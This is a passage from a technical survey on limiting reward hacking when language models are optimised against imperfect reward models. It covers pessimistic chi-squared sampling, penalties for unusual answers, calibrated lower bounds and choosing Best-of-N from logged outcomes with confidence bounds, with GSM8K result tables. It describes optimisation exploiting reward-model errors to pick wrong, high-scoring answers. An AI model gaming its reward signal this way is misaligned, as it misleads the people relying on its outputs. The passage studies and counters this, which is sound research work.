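V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √K(π)·ε ≥ V̂(π) − β·K(π)/2 − ε²/(2β), for any β > 0.

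The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises V̂(π) − β·K(π)/2 has the highest lower bound of this form. That policy gives each answer with probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − t)/β),

where r̂(y) is the predicted reward and the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Huang and colleagues describe this as regularisation by the chi-squared divergence, which equals (K(π) − 1)/2. Their algorithm approximates the policy as follows:

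1. Draw N answers from the original model and use their predicted rewards to estimate t.
2. Go through another N answers, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂(y) − t), and return the first one accepted.
3. If no answer is accepted, return one more answer from the original model.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a reward of 0.2 and 49.9% have a reward of 0.6, both predicted correctly. The remaining 0.1% have a predicted reward of 1 but are really worth 0, so ε² is 0.001. The lower bounds in this table use the tighter margin √K(π)·ε:

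| Rule | Chance of a worthless answer | Predicted value | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the original model | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Maximizing the mean would select best-of-1,000, while maximizing the lower bound would select the pessimistic rule, which needs about six draws per accepted answer here. Sampling more answers makes the approximation more accurate without raising the chance of a worthless answer above about 0.6%.

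Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the pessimistic rule's regret is at most a constant times √K(π*)·ε, where π* is the policy used for comparison. No method can guarantee a better bound, apart from the constant. Best-of-N, even with the ideal N, in general guarantees only a bound proportional to ε^(2/3). Dividing ε by eight therefore divides the pessimistic rule's bound by eight, but the best-of-N bound only by four.

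The suitable β depends on ε and K(π*), which the analyst usually doesn't know. In the example, a β of 0.0004 or less makes the rule choose a worthless answer every time. But for any fixed β, the guarantee has a floor that doesn't drop as N grows.

#### Tests of the sampling rule

The experiments used questions in mathematics and chemistry, where "true reward" means a correct final answer. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the original model, Phi-3-Mini, for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-8,192:

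| Task | OASST, 1.4 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH, harder maths | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

(The columns are reward models, with their numbers of parameters.)

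The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N hurt performance and the pessimistic rule did not. Huang and colleagues say that many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured their rule, because they used the best β for it but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N should do nearly as well on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. The next section covers how to choose N from logged outcomes.

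The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure of success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use the win rate, which is how often one answer beats another, regardless of margin. They prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure and propose a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking.

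### Penalising unusual answers

The pessimistic sampling rule limits every departure from the original model, including those towards better answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and instead give each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they score each answer by its predicted reward minus a multiple of that error.

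They trained the network on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it with answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy at the best N up to 512, or at N = 512:

| Task | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

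On GSM8K, the penalty prevented almost all of the decline and did better than the reward model alone did at its best N. On the two harder tasks, the reward model's score was misleading, and choosing the most typical answer without it worked better than combining the two.

Some of the gain may come from penalizing badly formatted answers rather than from measuring uncertainty. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Typical answers followed the format, so the penalty also lowered the rank of answers that didn't.

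The language models optimised by Huang and colleagues, by Yu and colleagues and in the four-evaluator experiment had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. These tests don't show how well the methods work on the much larger models now in use.

### What a calibrated bound would add

A calibrated lower bound has a known error probability, but the minimum of several scores has one only under special conditions. For example, suppose five models have independent errors, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The minimum exceeds the true reward only if all five errors are positive, which has probability 1/32, or about 3%, so the minimum is a 97% lower bound for a single answer.

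The probability that all five models overestimate the reward rises from 1/32 when their errors are independent to 1/6 if the errors are normal and any two have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are identical, it is 1/2. An analyst can't detect a large shared error from the five scores alone, and so can't tell which of these cases applies. How cautious the minimum is also depends on the number of models. With three independent models, the probability that all of them overestimate is 12.5%, and with ten it is 0.1%.

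The multiple-comparisons problem applies here too. If the minimum over the reward models has a 3% chance of overestimating each answer's true reward, there is a 95% chance that it overestimates at least one of 100 independent answers. Best-of-N tends to pick such answers, so a lower bound for the chosen answer would need to hold for all 100 simultaneously.

The minimum can also be too cautious about a policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Each model's average score is 0.5, but the average of the minimum scores is 0. The robust method in the gridworld section was similarly too cautious because it assumed the most harmful error at every state and action.

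Hahami and colleagues argue that a disagreement penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. Ordinary training makes this less likely because it treats a pair that 51% of people would judge one way the same as a pair that 99% would. They recommend using labels that preserve annotators' confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

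An analyst would still have to check the bound against human judgements of the optimised language model's answers. Calibrating it on the original model's answers isn't enough, because optimisation moves towards answers that were rare in that sample. Further training against the same bound can change the answers again, so the analyst would have to repeat the check on new answers after each round.

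## Choosing how many answers a language model should sample

An analyst can choose N to limit how strongly Best-of-N sampling optimises against the reward model, instead of changing the reward model itself. Each N is a separate policy, and the baseline is N = 1, the original model. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues choose N once by the mean objective and once by the lower-bound objective, using the same data and estimates.

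### Why accuracy can peak and then fall

Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a question. Answer b is correct, but the scoring model ranks the wrong answer c above it. The table gives the chance that Best-of-N returns each answer:

| Answer, from lowest to highest score | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, wrong | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| b, correct | 30% | 39% | 35% | 3% |
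| c, wrong | 20% | 36% | 59% | 97% |

Accuracy, in the middle row, rises and then falls, as in the previous section's maths example. The average score rises throughout, so the analyst can't tell from the scores alone where to stop.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems, and trained a scoring model to predict whether a solution was correct. Accuracy improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell as they sampled more. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the scoring model rated highly.

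A formula for one such curve appears in the work of Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be proportional to u¹²(1 − u). True reward then rises up to a rank of about 0.92 and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under Best-of-N is proportional to

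N/((N + 12)(N + 13)).

If the best possible answer is worth 1, this average is 0.19 for N = 1, 0.68 for N = 12 or 13, and 0.27 for N = 100.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the Best-of-N curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem is too general. If the correct answers are those with scores between the 50th and 70th percentiles and those in the top 0.01%, accuracy is 20% for N = 1, 24% for N = 2, 0.3% for N = 20 and 63% for N = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion holds for Best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises.

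### The probability ratio from an answer's rank

The log contains one answer per prompt, drawn from the original model, and its true reward. To evaluate another N by importance sampling, the analyst needs the ratio between the probability that Best-of-N returns the logged answer and the probability that the original model does. Companies that sell access to language models often don't reveal the probabilities of complete answers, but a customer can request more answers to the same prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues show that these extra answers are enough to estimate the ratio, because it depends only on how the logged answer ranks among the model's other answers.

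Let F be the probability that a fresh answer from the original model scores no higher than the logged one, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns the logged answer if none of the N answers scores higher and at least one is a copy of it. If different answers never have equal scores, this has probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive. The original model gives the answer with probability F − F⁻, so the ratio is

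w = (Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ)/(F − F⁻).

For answer b in the table, F is 0.8 and F⁻ is 0.5. With N = 4, the ratio is (0.4096 − 0.0625)/0.3 ≈ 1.16, which matches the rise from 30% to 35%. The ratios for a and c are 0.125 and 2.95.

The analyst has to estimate F and F⁻ from M extra answers to each prompt. Putting these estimates into the formula would bias the ratio, because raising them to the power N distorts their errors. Schweisthal and colleagues instead consider every possible group of N − 1 extra answers, find the share of groups that the logged answer would beat, and multiply by N. Copies of the logged answer count as ties. A counting formula gives the result without listing the groups, and the same extra answers can be used for every N.

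With 511 extra answers and N = 256, a logged answer that outscores all of them has a ratio of 256. If one extra answer outscores it, the ratio is 128, and if ten do, it is 0.23. At this N, almost all the information comes from the few prompts where the logged answer ranks near the top.

### Estimating the value of each N

The ratio goes into a doubly robust estimate, the kind that Jiang and Li used in Mountain Car. It needs a predictor of true reward, which can be a different model from the one that ranks the answers. The estimate for one prompt is

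(average predicted reward of the Best-of-N winner) + w · (true reward − predicted reward of the logged answer).

The first term averages over every group of N answers in the prompt's pool. The analyst then averages the estimates over all prompts. The result is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, provided the analyst built both the predictor and the scoring model without using the log.

Two simpler estimators serve as comparisons. The *plug-in* estimator keeps only the first term, so it doesn't correct the predictor's errors. Importance sampling multiplies each true reward by w and uses no predictor. On GSM8K with N = 256, the importance sampling confidence intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones.

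### Two rules and a simultaneous bound

The first rule is the mean objective, and the second is a lower-bound objective with a fallback. Let Δ̂(N) be the estimated improvement of N over N = 1, and s(N) its standard error. The rule picks the N with the highest value of

Δ̂(N) − c·s(N),

and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The improvement is computed separately for each prompt before averaging, so differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel.

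The experiments tested N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, which gives eight comparisons with the baseline. Using a separate 95% bound for each comparison, with c = 1.645, would create a multiple-comparisons problem, because the chance of at least one error is up to 34% for eight independent estimates. Dividing δ by eight raises c to 2.50, but this ignores the correlation between the estimates. For example, the ratios for N = 128 and N = 256 have a correlation of about 0.94, because both are large for the same top-ranked answers.

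The *multiplier bootstrap* adjusts c to the actual correlations:

1. For each prompt and each N, compute how far the prompt's estimated improvement is from the average for that N.
2. Draw one random number for each prompt from a standard normal distribution, and multiply all eight of that prompt's deviations by it.
3. For each N, add up the results over the prompts and divide by the standard deviation of the sum. Record the largest of the eight values.
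4. Repeat the second and third steps 2,000 times, and set c to the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

Using one random number for all eight deviations preserves the correlations between the candidates. If the eight estimates were perfectly correlated, c would be about 1.645, and if they were independent, it would be about 2.49. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012) prove in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* that the procedure works for large samples whatever the correlations, even when there are far more averages than observations.

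All eight bounds then hold simultaneously with probability close to 95%, so the analyst can search among them and make the final decision on the same data. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the selected N is at least as good as N = 1 with probability at least 1 − δ, minus a term that vanishes as the log grows. This *no-harm guarantee* is therefore asymptotic and doesn't specify how many prompts are enough. They also prove that, with enough data, both rules achieve the value of the best candidate.

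The guarantee only requires the chosen N to have a lower bound above zero. An analyst could therefore pick the N with the highest estimate among all candidates that meet this condition and have the same protection. This rule would maximize the estimated mean and use the bound as a constraint. Schweisthal and colleagues don't test this rule, though it might have recovered some of the gain that theirs gave up.

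### Results on GSM8K

The experiment used three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B) and two scoring models. For every question, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers from each language model, along with each answer's score from both scoring models and whether it was correct. They used 3,500 training questions to fit the predictor, which converts a score into the probability that an answer is correct, and 3,973 others to choose N.

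In each repetition, they revealed whether one randomly chosen answer per question was correct and used the other 511 only for ranking and prediction. They then measured the accuracy of the chosen N on 1,319 separate test questions. The table gives the average gain over N = 1 in percentage points, followed by the violation rate, which is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N was less accurate than N = 1. The last two columns use doubly robust estimates:

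| Scoring and language model | Fixed N = 256 | Plug-in, highest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | 4.23 / 0% | 4.84 / 0% | 4.51 / 0% | 3.98 / 0% |
| OASST, Llama | −0.51 / 100% | 0.33 / 0% | −0.09 / 53% | −0.05 / 12% |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.50 / 100% | −0.28 / 100% | −0.82 / 73% | −0.19 / 14% |
| Skywork, Gemma | 23.71 / 0% | 23.71 / 0% | 22.91 / 0% | 20.57 / 0% |
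| Skywork, Llama | 15.92 / 0% | 15.92 / 0% | 15.07 / 0% | 14.12 / 0% |
| Skywork, Qwen | 3.11 / 0% | 3.11 / 0% | 2.91 / 0% | 2.23 / 0% |

The lower bound helped most with Qwen and the OASST scoring model, where N = 1 was the best choice. Selecting by the mean objective gave a median N of 64 and lost 0.82 points on average, while the lower-bound rule usually kept N = 1. The loss it avoided was small in absolute terms, since even using N = 256 lost only 1.5 points.

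With the Skywork scoring model, no rule did any harm, so caution only reduced the gain, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The reduction was larger with importance sampling, which has larger standard errors. For Qwen and Skywork, importance sampling gained 2.57 points under the mean objective but only 0.38 under the lower bound.

Plug-in selection had a higher average gain than the doubly robust mean objective in all six settings, even though its value estimates were so biased that its 95% intervals never contained the true value for N of 4 or more. The bias was nearly the same for every N, so it barely affected the ranking of the candidates, and the estimates had very little random error.

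This success depends on the predictor. In a synthetic test with 4,096 prompts, the scoring function overrated some rare, bad answers, and the predictor also overestimated their rewards. The best choice was N = 8, with a gain of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plug-in selection chose N = 256 and lost 0.380 on average, with a violation rate of 100%. The doubly robust estimates were accurate enough that the bound made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.069 under the mean objective and 0.067 under the lower bound. Neither rule did harm in 300 repetitions.

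Adding a lower bound to the plug-in estimates left the results unchanged in all six GSM8K settings, and the violation rate in the synthetic test stayed at 100%. The plug-in standard error measures how much predictions vary between prompts, not how wrong they are.

### Why violations exceeded 5%

Violation rates of 12% and 14% exceed the 5% that the guarantee permits for large logs, and chance is an unlikely explanation after 100 repetitions. The cause is probably that the logs contain too little information about large N. For Best-of-N, the average squared ratio is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so n prompts are equivalent to only about 2n/N direct observations of the Best-of-N policy. This ratio grows much more slowly than in earlier sections, where growth was exponential in the number of steps, but at N = 256 it still reduces 3,973 prompts to the equivalent of about 31 observations. Schweisthal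 and colleagues measured an effective sample size of about 25.

For Qwen with OASST, the estimate for N = 256 had a typical error of 5.8 percentage points, nearly four times the 1.5-point loss that had to be detected. Reducing the error to half that loss would take about 60 times as many prompts, or nearly 240,000.

The doubly robust intervals were also too narrow at this N. Across the six settings, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of repetitions. The importance sampling intervals contained it in 92% to 95%, and the lower-bound rule based on them had violation rates of 0% and 1% in the two difficult settings.

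The direction of rare errors may explain this difference. Suppose the predictor gives top-scoring answers a 95% chance of being correct, but the true figure is 90%. The correction is then slightly positive for most prompts and strongly negative for the few with wrong answers. If 25 prompts carry nearly all the weight, there is a 7% chance that all 25 answers are correct. If they are, the estimate is close to 100% and its measured standard error is small, so the lower bound is too high. When the log lacks heavily weighted correct answers, importance sampling usually gives an estimate that is too low, which is the safer mistake.

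Adding N = 512 to the candidates raised the violation rate of the doubly robust lower-bound rule from 12% to 24% for Llama, and from 14% to 33% for Qwen. A simultaneous bound should allow for an extra candidate, but it can't when the standard error of that candidate's estimate is unreliable. It is therefore safer to exclude values of N whose performance can barely be measured from the log before applying either rule.

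### Tuning N without uncertainty estimates

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, also uses true rewards to find the best N, but it has no confidence bound. It converts scores into ranks u between 0 and 1, and solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. This is the condition for the average true reward to stop changing as N increases. The method rounds the solution to a whole number. It is a version of the mean objective, and if the curve turns more than once, it may find the wrong turning point.

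HedgeTune needs the true reward of every sampled answer, while Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one true reward per prompt. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, all scored by a larger "gold" reward model. With about ten million true rewards, random error is small and a confidence bound would add little. If people had to judge the answers, the analyst would have far fewer true rewards and more reason to use a bound. Khalaf and colleagues don't report how often HedgeTune chooses an N worse than 1, so there is no violation rate to compare.

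They also tune a softer rule that fixes N and picks one of the answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a greater chance. In a test where the scores were misleading for only the top 5% of answers, the tuned rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N once N reached about 50.

Yu and colleagues penalise the scores of unusual answers rather than changing N. They prove that this penalty improves on ordinary Best-of-N in a simplified model. An analyst could combine the two approaches by ranking answers by their penalised scores and then choosing N from logged outcomes, since the rank-based ratio works for any scoring function fixed in advance.

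Either way, the analyst needs true rewards for the original model's answers. For tasks without a correct answer, Schweisthal and colleagues extend their estimator to logs in which people compare two independently sampled answers. The extra answers must come from the same model as the logged ones. If the provider updates the model before the extra answers are sampled, the ranks no longer give the right ratios, and the analyst has to collect a new log.
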